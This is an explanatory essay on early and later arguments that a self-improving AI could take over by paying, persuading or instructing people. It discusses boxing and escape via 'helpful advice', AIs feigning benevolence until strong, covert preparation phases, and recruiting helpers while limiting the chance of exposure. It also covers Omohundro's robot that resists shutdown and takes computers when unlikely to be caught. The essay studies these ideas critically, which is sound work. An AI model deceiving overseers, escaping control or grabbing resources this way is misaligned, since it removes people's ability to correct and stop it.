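# How a self-improving AI could gain power through people: the early arguments and the evidence since

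## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Since the 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a program able to improve its own design could gain power over human affairs even without a body, because it could pay, persuade or instruct people to act for it. They were answering a common and fairly reasonable doubt about how a program could do anything in the world. It cannot carry a parcel or open a door, and someone can usually unplug the computer it runs on.

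Many powerful people also do little directly in the physical world. A shipping executive moves thousands of containers by sending messages that other people read and act on. Anything that can send the same messages and have readers take them seriously can, in principle, move the same containers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the argument, are still asked how a digital AI could affect the physical world. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that it would have many ways to do so. It could take over robots by hacking or by tricking people into giving it access. Or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

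People are therefore one route to power among several, and an AI with its own robots and factories would have little use for them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) compared two assumptions. Under the first, an AI lives inside the world economy and must cooperate with humans to succeed and survive, whatever its goals. Under the second, it already has advanced nanotechnology (the ability to build things molecule by molecule) and doesn't need to bargain with anyone. The argument about people concerns the period when an AI has become very capable but still depends on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later included this period in an account of takeover in phases. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect such a period; according to The Spectator's summary of their book, a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first.

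### Self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

A seed AI, a term from Yudkowsky, is an AI built to improve its own design, starting from modest ability. It would go through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes it better at making the next one. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Recursive self-improvement* contrasts this with a series of gains that make a program better at its task but no better at improving itself. AI companies in 2026 use their own models for much of their coding and a growing part of their research, but people still do some of the work, so the process is not fully automated.

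Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and at some stage to take control. The best-known version comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

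This assumes that somebody builds the first such machine, and Good defended that assumption with an argument about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine as intelligent as a man would not be worth building, because people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be poor value for money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence for twice the money. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had started with a machine that had only a lizard's potential. He thought a machine with a human baby's potential would cost many times as much, and one with the infant Newton's potential only slightly more than that. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and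 more economical machine.

He had no measurements to support these ratios and said he was speculating. His forecasts were too early. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

J. Storrs Hall also pointed out a gap in this reasoning in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). Suppose people can, given enough time, build an AI equal to a human. That AI could then build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the human or the AI could keep improving without limit. The gap is easy to miss in Good's definition because it starts with a machine already far more capable than its designers.

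How far an AI can improve itself then depends largely on whether the gains shrink. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at AI research, but researchers of any kind tend to find the easiest improvements first. As a simple illustration, suppose each round of improvement brings half the gain of the round before. The total is then never more than twice the first gain, however many rounds there are. If each round instead brings a tenth more than the one before, the total grows without limit.

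Yudkowsky and his co-authors leaned towards fast growth. They wrote that humans are probably the first species able to build a technological civilisation and quite possibly the dumbest, so intelligence well above ours should be possible. They also expected a surplus of hardware on which an AI could run many fast copies of itself. Alexey Turchin, in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, judged that returns fall off logarithmically at each level of an AI's design, from hardware up to the master algorithm, but that gains across some thirty sublevels could multiply. These are informed guesses. Anders Sandberg, reviewing the formal work in 2010, found "a notable lack of models" of how an explosion could occur, and Yudkowsky quoted this approvingly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

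Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability, whether it takes hours or decades. In 2001, Yudkowsky contrasted a slow takeoff of months or years with a "hard" one of weeks or hours, and thought a very fast takeoff the most likely. The speed determines how long people would have to notice what was happening and stop it.

### How an AI could get people to act

A human intermediary is a person whose actions serve an AI's aim, whether or not the person knows it. An AI could recruit one by payment, persuasion or instruction. A courier delivers a parcel for a fee and needn't care who ordered it. A voter who has been persuaded of a view acts on it without pay because she now believes it. An employee who receives what looks like a routine order, such as updating a supplier's bank details, follows it because that is part of the job.

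Each channel requires something different and can fail in a different way. To pay people, an AI needs money and an account to send it from. To persuade them, it must hold their attention and offer reasons that are good or seem good. To instruct them, it must pass for someone entitled to give the order, unless an organisation has actually given it that authority. Payments leave records, a persuaded voter may change her mind next week, and a phone call to the supposed sender can expose a false order. Real cases often combine channels. For example, a fraudster who poses as the chief executive and begs for secrecy is instructing and persuading in the same email.

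Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He expected people to fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

It also matters whether intermediaries know they are working for an AI. A courier who thinks the customer is a small business needs no loyalty to any AI and has nothing to confess, but he will do only errands that look normal and can't be relied on to improvise when something goes wrong. A knowing helper, who shares the AI's aim or wants what it offers, can take risks and use judgement on its behalf, but can also go to the police. Many people fall between these two cases because they know they are dealing with an AI but don't know what the errand is for. This group is likely to grow as AI systems take on more ordinary office work.

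### The argument in five premises

The early writers did not number their steps, but their case comes apart into five premises:

1. Superior skill: the AI comes to exceed people in the skills that matter for gaining power.
2. Conflicting aims: it pursues something that people would not grant.
3. Access to people: it can reach them, directly or through the systems they use.
4. Compliance: enough of them do what it asks.
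5. Lasting power: their actions add up to power that others cannot undo in time.

If all five hold, an AI takes over, meaning it gains power over human affairs that people can't take back. This conclusion does not follow if any one of the five fails.

Without superior skill, the AI would be in much the same position as the human schemers who have always existed, since its opponents would be as clever as it is and far more numerous.

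Without conflicting aims, the scenario looks a lot like the future Good hoped for. Good imagined machines that, "properly motivated", would make useful political and economic suggestions. People would have an effective *deus ex machina* provided that the suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was half joking, but the joke is about how little it might take to get people to comply. He also imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to merge, which he called a possible route to world government. The machines in these examples have enormous influence through advice alone. Good did not consider this a disaster, because he assumed that the machine would have the right motives and that the United Nations would control it.

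Good knew that this was an assumption. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The later literature on AI risk is largely about that condition. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued that it could fail even if the AI bore no malice. They reasoned that human survival takes scarce resources, that an AI might have other uses for them, and that such an AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

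Other safety proposals try to limit the AI's access to the world rather than shape its aims. Boxing cuts an AI off from the world except for a narrow link to its keepers. An AI in a perfect box has no "real-world traction", the phrase that MIRI's web version of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses for things like access to data networks and robots. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found.) But if a boxed AI can give answers, someone will read them, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that a fast enough mind could free itself by giving its keepers "helpful advice".

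Getting people to comply does little for an AI seeking to take over unless it leads to lasting power. A program that hires a thousand couriers only gets a thousand parcels delivered. To take over, it would have to use those deliveries to build something larger, perhaps a working laboratory or control of a company, before anyone noticed the pattern and reversed it. Sceptics often accept the earlier steps of the argument but not this one.

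Because all five premises must hold, moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance. That assumption matters because the premises are not independent. An AI far better than people at planning and persuasion could also more easily get people to comply and protect its gains, so the later premises should be more likely if the first is true.

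Self-improvement was introduced into the argument to explain how an AI could become more skilled than people. If takeoff is fast, it also partly explains how the AI's power could last, because Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues thought that an AI might become superintelligent before researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. Self-improvement doesn't show that the AI's aims conflict with ours or that the AI can reach anyone.

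Turchin holds that an AI could reach at least mild superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), argued that even "merely human-level" AIs would be dangerous if there were enough of them, because they could quickly come to rival human civilisation in population and resources. He compared them to a large and fast-growing group of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. His argument relies on the number of AIs rather than the superior intelligence Good described, so it could hold even if an intelligence explosion never happens.

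### What each kind of evidence can test

There was nothing to test when Good wrote, but there is now a fair amount of evidence. Its quality is very mixed, and no single kind of evidence provides observations for all five premises. In the table, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or payments. A gatekeeper is the person who decides whether to release a boxed AI.

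| Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human history and comparisons with animals | Superior skill, compliance, lasting power | The cases involve people or animals, so the step to AI is an analogy |
| Role-play games in which a person plays a boxed AI | Compliance by a single gatekeeper | The player has only human skill, and the danger is pretend |
| Controlled experiments on AI persuasion | Superior skill and compliance, for persuasion only | A changed opinion is a long way from a risky or costly act |
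| AI agents that hire or direct people | Access and compliance, mainly for payment and instruction | Small errands show little about large plans |
| Expert judgement and official risk assessments | All five | Much of it is opinion about events that nobody has observed |

These sources provide the least evidence about conflicting aims. A person who takes a job from an AI agent behaves much the same whether the agent's purpose is harmless or not, so even a long record of completed jobs provides almost no evidence about the agent's purpose. Researchers have to study purposes separately, for instance by watching what a system does when its instructions conflict or when it appears to be unobserved.

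Lasting power is hard to study for another reason. An experimenter can count how many of a hundred people comply with a request, but cannot run a takeover to test whether the separate steps would work together. Most of the evidence has to come from historical cases and expert judgement, with some inferred from smaller failures that people caught in time.

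## The first arguments, 1993 to 2010

The early texts mostly mention people in passing. They are about confinement, self-improvement, or how to give an AI decent aims, and a human helper appears when the AI needs someone to act in the physical world. A reader has to piece the argument together from scattered passages, which differ in their premises and in how the AI gains power through people.

### Vinge's prisoner

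Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented his paper at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to that range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk.

Vinge's argument about people was a reply to Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming, but he thought their makers could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their output, and use it safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, given some years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally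 set them free.

The word "incidentally" is important because the keepers never decide to let the prisoner out. They follow its advice because it is useful to them (say, a design for a faster computer that they can't fully check), and the release is a side effect. This is a mild form of persuasion, with the keepers as unwitting intermediaries. It is probably easier than asking a gatekeeper outright for release, as players of the later AI-box games had to do. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the paper, leaves this point out, and its prisoner just finds "a way to escape".

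Vinge called a mind of this kind "weakly" superhuman, meaning that it thinks as a human does, only much faster. The prisoner was his easy case because it relies only on speed. "Strong" superhumanity would differ in quality. Vinge's example was that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years still might not arrive at a single human insight. He thought the strong kind was the better basis for guessing what the world would be like after superintelligence.

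Speed alone may not be enough for a confined AI to escape by influencing its keepers. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million-fold speed-up, three weeks outside are about 57,000 years inside. But if the keepers read and answer once a day, the AI gets only twenty-one exchanges. It can spend some 2,700 years on each message, but it can learn about its readers only as fast as they reveal themselves. Speed helps enormously with planning but much less with finding things out. The argument therefore looks stronger for a strongly superhuman mind, which might read people well from very little information, than for the fast but human-level mind that Vinge described.

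Vinge also argued that if the rules built into a machine's mind were strict enough to be safe, the machine would be less able than an unrestricted one, and competition between people would then favour the dangerous model. No AI has to manipulate anyone for this to happen. The argument matters for the third premise, access, since an owner may connect an AI to the world simply because a competitor has already done so.

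Vinge argues that a confined mind would have superior skill, access to people and their compliance. He assumes that it would want to leave, and he says very little about how it would gain lasting power after escaping, because he expected runaway progress to follow from the mere existence of such minds.

### Willing helpers

In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he kept revising until 2001, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that a group of supporters build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, run it on rented supercomputers and let it take charge. He most feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which the AI was meant to prevent by arriving first.

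In this story, the AI becomes intelligent enough to take over the leadership of the project and to create nanotechnology, probably at almost the same time. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI only somewhat above human level "might have trouble renting a nanotechnology lab without attracting attention", so its backers should keep one ready in the basement. He guessed that the work there would take a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. Tiny machines would then spread quietly around the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. The AI would reveal itself only after that.

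This is one of the first concrete accounts of an AI gaining power through people, and Yudkowsky, who wrote it, was in favour. The AI gives orders to helpers who know exactly what they are serving and have gladly given it authority. Yudkowsky had already persuaded them with his essays, so the AI doesn't have to do anything to win access or compliance. Its aims don't conflict with its helpers' aims, but the rest of humanity has no say. He wrote that supporters should be ready to evade AI regulation if they couldn't stop it, and he hoped that supercomputer vendors would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye".

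A note at the top says much of the document is obsolete, mostly because he had come to think that a small private team could build a seed AI without first creating a whole industry. The note does not single out the basement laboratory. The passage still gives sceptics some support, because even a sympathetic author thought that an AI might struggle to rent a laboratory unnoticed, and his solution was for loyal humans to arrange it beforehand.

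By 2001 Yudkowsky had turned to what happens when the AI's aims are wrong. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that an unfriendly AI loose on the internet would definitely be a total loss for humanity, and that one locked in a basement, with no internet and a plain text terminal, would "probably" be a total loss too. The AI in the basement could get out only through whoever sat at the terminal, so this is a very strong claim about persuasion. Yudkowsky didn't defend it there. He said it belonged to a different subject and asked readers to take it as given for the moment.

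The same book does describe something like a mechanism, although Yudkowsky introduced it for a benign purpose. He used the term "Bayesian boundary" for the point at which an AI understands its programmers well enough to anticipate everything they will tell it. He thought a human mind, at the relevant level, might consist of a few hundred or a few thousand interacting parts that an advanced AI could keep track of. A well-meaning AI would use such a model to work out what its programmers would have asked for. A hostile AI could use the same model to work out what to type to them. Whether a person can be modeled that completely is an open question, and Yudkowsky told readers who thought it impossible that they had no need to worry about this danger.

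He also proposed an alarm to help people notice a takeoff in time. Suppose a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If 50,000 accumulate without a programmer's approval, it should stop improving itself and page the staff, and at 51,000 it should shut down. The program has to check the count after every improvement, because it could make many within an hour. He called this a makeshift safeguard, and thought that past a certain level of ability it would work only if the AI agreed with the reasons for it.

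### A parcel and a person

The best-known version of the argument is in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophes that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had drafted the chapter by August 2006.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI with an internet connection has solved a hard problem in biochemistry. It emails orders to commercial laboratories that make materials to specification and send them by courier. It also finds at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into receiving the parcels and combining the contents as instructed. This produces crude molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery. After perhaps a week, the AI has nanotechnology and no further use for people. Yudkowsky remarked that an AI with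 nanotechnology would not need to bother with robot armies, blackmail or economic coercion.

That one phrase covers all three channels. A fee is payment. Blackmail is closest to persuasion, because it gives the victim a reason to comply. The background story could work as persuasion ("you are helping to cure a disease") or as instruction, if the person believes an employer sent the order. The recruit is one of several intermediaries. Technicians make the materials, a courier carries them and a bank moves the money, all as part of their ordinary work.

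The scenario requires only a weak form of the fourth premise, because only a few people need to comply. Roughly a billion people were online in 2006, so a job that only one person in 100,000 would accept still had about 10,000 potential takers. An AI that asked people at random would have to approach about 100,000 of them on average to find one, and somebody would surely tell others. It would therefore need to be good at choosing whom to ask, more than at persuading reluctant strangers. Ordinary fraudsters choose their targets well enough to make a living.

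The argument depends most on its fifth premise. One person's afternoon of work leads to lasting power only because the product is assumed to be extraordinary, and chemists have doubted that it could exist.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known case against Drexler's molecular machines in a 2001 *Scientific American* article and in an exchange of letters with Drexler that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003. He argued that mechanical "fingers" made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky to put other atoms where a designer wants them. He also argued that machines that worked like the ones in living cells would need water, so they could not make the many materials that water spoils. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already show that molecular machines can build things. But Smalley's second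 point applies directly to Yudkowsky's scenario, which starts with biological machinery and has to use it to reach something far more general. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how capable such manufacturing would become.

Another doubt is that laboratory procedures that should work on paper usually fail the first time. The recruit in the scenario follows instructions once and succeeds. A real one might need to report what went wrong, wait for new parcels and try again, and would have more chances at each round to get bored or suspicious.

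Yudkowsky had already replied to this in the chapter. He wrote that the scenario was only what he himself had thought of, and that a far better mind would think of something better. If one path were blocked, it would take another. He compared this to playing chess against a stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the moves.

The chess comparison works up to a point, but chess players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts with only a king will lose to a club player with a queen and a rook, however deeply the grandmaster thinks. An AI that starts with only an email account may be in a similar position, though the mail-order scenario was supposed to show otherwise. The general claim may still be true if the chemistry fails, but it would lose its best example.

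### Without the parcel

Without the molecular machinery, the AI can still earn money, hire people and talk to them, but it never reaches the point where it stops needing them. Somebody has to run the power stations and repair the computers, so the AI must keep a very large number of people cooperating, most of them unknowingly, for years instead of a week. During that time, governments, competitors and journalists are all free to investigate what it is doing.

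In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted the usual ways of imagining a superhuman AI into three families. The first compares it to a human genius, who might patent inventions, make money on the stock market or lead a political bloc. The second compares it to a civilisation from the future, with technology centuries ahead of ours. The third compares it to another species, with methods as far beyond us as a gun is beyond a wolf. He granted that if the genius comparison were right, one hostile AI would not be much more of a threat than one hostile human genius. A whole population of such AIs would be more like a rival nation, which might win a war or come to dominate the economy.

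He thought it unlikely that AI would climb all the way from an amoeba to a village idiot and then stop at genius, and he may have been right. But the chemists' objection leaves only the routes through money and politics, which he associated with an opponent people might beat. Without the parcel, the argument still supports the claim that an AI could gain a great deal of influence. To show that an AI could gain power that nobody can take back, it needs a new account of the fifth premise.

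### How long people take

The chapter also dealt with an objection about speed: however fast an AI thinks, it can act only as fast as its hands, and at first its hands belong to people. Yudkowsky called this a failure of imagination. The arithmetic shows where each side has a point. For a plan in which the thinking comes first and the errands follow,

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + time people take

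Suppose a plan needs ten years of human-level thought and one week of deliveries. At a million-fold speed-up, the thinking takes about five minutes, but the deliveries still take a week. The AI finishes in seven days and five minutes, while a human planner would need just over ten years. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save only about five more minutes. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law: once one part of a job is fast enough, the other parts determine nearly all of the total time.

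Hiring more people shortens some of the rest. Suppose a bigger project has sixty week-long errands, in four stages of fifteen. The errands within a stage are independent, but no stage can begin until the previous one is finished. To show the effect of needing secrecy, suppose also that each person hired has a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, whatever the others do.

| People hired | Time needed | Chance that at least one reports it |
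|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 weeks | 2% |
| 5 | 12 weeks | 10% |
| 15 | 4 weeks | 26% |
| 60 | 4 weeks | 70% |

A bigger team can save time up to fifteen people, though not every extra hire helps. Six people need three weeks for each stage, the same as five. Beyond fifteen, extra hires save no time because the four stages have to happen one after another. They could stand in for anyone who fails to turn up, but each is also another person who might talk. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and an AI might lower it a good deal by choosing its people carefully or keeping the errands dull, but the shape of the trade-off would stay the same.

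An AI can therefore go faster only by finding a plan with fewer stages. Vinge observed that natural selection has to try everything out in the world, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. An AI might replace still more trials with thought. While the recruit waits a week for a parcel, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person has the equivalent of about 19,000 years to prepare for the result. But thought alone can't supply facts that nobody has measured, so a plan that depends on such facts has to wait until someone measures them. The speed objection is really a dispute about how many rounds of contact with the world a takeover would need. Yudkowsky's scenario has about one, while a takeover through companies and elections would have hundreds.

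### Why an AI would want resources at all

None of this explains why an AI would try to gain power. In a 2001 book, Yudkowsky dismissed the popular idea that an AI would rebel, arguing that selfishness and resentment are products of evolution and don't appear in source code by themselves. Yet the same book mentions an AI that resents nobody but kills everyone by converting the solar system into the computers it needs to solve a famous mathematical problem.

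Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, turned this kind of example into a general argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. The drives he listed include improving itself, protecting itself, keeping its goals unchanged, and acquiring resources. He argued that a system would seek resources because any computation or physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, and having more of these helps it achieve almost any goal more fully or more surely. As an example, he wrote that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

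Money and people willing to run errands are both resources, so Omohundro's argument gives an AI with a harmless-sounding goal a reason to use all three channels. The argument mostly supports the second premise, conflicting aims, and doesn't assume that the AI is malicious.

It also predicts that the same AI will behave differently in different circumstances. Suppose the chess robot's only goal is to win a match, and it has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. Extra computers would raise that chance to 95 per cent, but it would have to take them without permission. If the owners have a 10 per cent chance of catching it and switching it off, taking the computers lowers its overall chance of winning to 85.5 per cent, so it doesn't take them. If the risk of getting caught falls to 1 per cent, taking them raises its overall chance to about 94 per cent, so it does. The robot's goal is the same in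 both cases, but people who had watched only the first might conclude that they had built an honest machine.

The robot in this example pursues a single goal without limit. A system that also gives weight to its owners' wishes, or that stops once a result is good enough, might never have reason to take the extra computers. Omohundro allowed for this by describing his drives as tendencies that designers can counteract. His argument gives a reason to expect trouble by default, but the strength of that default depends on how closely real systems resemble his single-minded agents, and in 2008 there was no evidence to check that against.

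### Hanson and the rest of the economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought an AI that wanted resources would find it much harder to get enough of them than Yudkowsky supposed. In late 2008 the two men argued about it at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

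Hanson accepted that AI could speed up growth enormously, but he doubted that one small project could keep the benefits to itself. Farming and industry had each made the human economy grow far faster, yet the first groups to try them did not end up owning everything. Others copied them, traded with them, or hired away the people who knew how it was done. He asked readers to imagine a company, "UberTool", whose tools are good at making better tools, and to ask why it would stop trading with everyone else. He pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had run a laboratory on much the same principle in the 1960s, and that the laboratory had produced remarkable things without coming to dominate the world.

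The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a project starts with one millionth of the world's productive capacity. It has to double about twenty times to match everyone else. If it doubles every month while the rest of the world doubles every fifteen years, it catches up in about twenty months. But if others copy its improvements after three months, the project is only three doublings ahead, or eight times as productive as it would be without its lead. Its share of the world's capacity is still less than one hundred-thousandth, and that share stops growing because everyone else now grows as fast as the project does. The outcome depends far less on how quickly the AI improves than on how quickly others copy its improvements.

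If Hanson is right, an AI that pays people would be one employer among many. It would have to outbid other firms, including firms with their own AIs, and rivals would have good reason to notice if it started buying large amounts of something unusual. It might get very rich, but its wealth would still depend on courts, customers and suppliers, so wealth would be a poor basis for power that nobody can take back.

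Yudkowsky replied that the past is a bad guide here because human brains stayed the same throughout it. Engelbart's laboratory had better tools, but its people were no cleverer than before. An AI that rewrites its own design, by contrast, would get better at making further improvements. He compared self-improving AI to the arrival of humans, who did not share their gains with chimpanzees. He also doubted that improvements would spread easily between AIs, since an insight that fits one design may be useless in another.

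In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had compared this suddenness to the start of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added material slowly and steadily, and the pile did very little until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement sets off fewer than 1,700 in all before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the process can go on indefinitely. Outside observers measuring progress might see hardly any difference between the two cases until it was too late.

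Neither man had data on AI systems that improve AI systems. Hanson had several historical cases, all involving human minds, and Yudkowsky had one, which involved a change in the mind itself but took millions of years. A fair reader in 2008 could reasonably have agreed with either man about how fast an AI would grow. But Hanson's argument seems stronger for any AI that has to work through people for a long time, because people leave jobs, talk to each other and sell what they know. An AI that dealt with people for only a week would give them little to pass on.

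### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote a line of praise for the front of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. But in an October 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he objected to the view that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very likely end the human race. He accepted that the risk was real but complained that nobody had carefully argued that disaster was so likely, and he tried to reconstruct the argument himself.

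The reconstruction's first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel found this plausible but irrelevant, since nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. He planned to raise an AI among people, teaching it much as one teaches a child, and saw no strong reason why its values should end up hostile to theirs. He also doubted the reconstruction's premise that human values are fragile, so that getting them slightly wrong would be as bad as getting them very wrong.

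His view of takeoff was closer to Yudkowsky's than one might expect. He thought a fast takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. Researchers would therefore spend years working with AIs that were clever but not yet dangerous, learning from them what to worry about. This matters for any scheme that relies on human intermediaries, because the first AIs to try one would probably be bad at it. Someone would catch an early AI offering money for an odd errand, and people would then watch for further attempts.

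Yudkowsky and colleagues published a short statement of the institute's case in the same year, but the 2008 chapter already contained the most direct answer to Goertzel's idea of bringing up an AI. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed that designers train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and make that happiness the machines' goal. Yudkowsky asked what such a machine would do once it had the power to rearrange matter. If it had really learned to produce a certain pattern, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its teachers would have seen nothing wrong. Hibbard replied that the analogy behind this did not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general, and that he had already replaced the proposal with a better one.

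Goertzel's gradual approach helps only if people can see the failures along the way. They would notice a clumsy attempt at bribery. But if an AI had learned the wrong lesson from its teachers, and for now could get what it wanted only by being useful to them, the people around it would think the teaching had worked.

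## How later writers changed the argument

By 2010 the argument depended on molecular machinery and on a takeoff fast enough to leave the AI far cleverer than anyone else, and many readers doubted both. Most later versions are meant to work without one or both. The AI they describe is usually more plausible, but it also needs people for longer.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience and kept nearly all of its parts, including Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario, which Bostrom retold in a boxed passage. His own contribution was to break "far cleverer" down into six skills, which he called superpowers. The notes of an online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 8*, list what an AI might do with each. The last column below adds how useful each skill would be to an AI that has to work through people.

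| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Use with human intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own mind | None directly, but it could lead to the other five |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Choosing whom to approach and in what order |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support | Persuasion, and passing for someone entitled to give orders |
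| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure | Funds for payment, and real accounts from which to send false orders |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | Inventions to sell or to offer as a reward |
| Economic productivity | Making money | Payment |

An AI with one of these skills could use it to get others. One that was good at AI research could build its own social skills. One that lacked research skills could use people to improve itself, as well as to take over. If it was only good at persuasion, it might talk human researchers into improving it, and if it was only good at making money, it might hire them.

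Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases, and the AI's need for people changes across them. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI does most of that work itself and perhaps acquires any superpowers it lacks. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be well-meaning and, if necessary, escapes. In the overt implementation phase, it acts openly, perhaps by first killing anyone who could oppose it.

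Human intermediaries matter most during covert preparation, when the AI is extremely capable but may still be unable to act physically without them. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, expected the AI to finish this phase with technology that made people unnecessary. His version of the argument therefore rests mainly on superior skill and lasting power. If an AI is better at persuasion than everyone else, people will almost certainly comply.

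As the reading-group notes explain, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI could use people on a very large scale long before any of its skills met that standard. Walmart directs about two million employees with sales of less than $1 trillion a year, in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Fraudsters talk people out of their savings every day without being more persuasive than everyone else combined.

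The test makes more sense for lasting power. Walmart can't take over the United States, because courts, police, competitors and its own staff would oppose it. An AI that had to keep power against all of them at once might well need something close to what Bostrom described.

He also argued that, in another sense, very little ability is enough. His "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" is the set of skills with which a patient, internally united agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thought human intelligence was already sufficient. But this definition leaves out opponents, who are the main difficulty for an AI that depends on people, so we can infer little from the low threshold about whether such an AI would win. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned his starting point, that slightly better minds gave humans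 their power over other animals.

### More routes, less intelligence

Bostrom had focused on a "decisive" strategic advantage, one large enough for world domination. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala added a lower threshold, a "major" strategic advantage, which is enough to do catastrophic harm to society. An AI might reach it by being very good at one thing, such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare, even if it were unremarkable at everything else.

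He also listed many ways an AI could get free, several of which don't require tricking anyone. An owner might release it to make money or keep up with competitors. Criminals might let it loose, or someone might decide that confining it was wrong.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, considered the same stage of development. They described a "young AI", slightly above human level, which is already improving itself and has to fight for its own survival. One of their paths from there to world power is collaboration with a large nation-state. A state would be a useful intermediary because it already has laboratories, money and police, and because it might otherwise investigate the AI.

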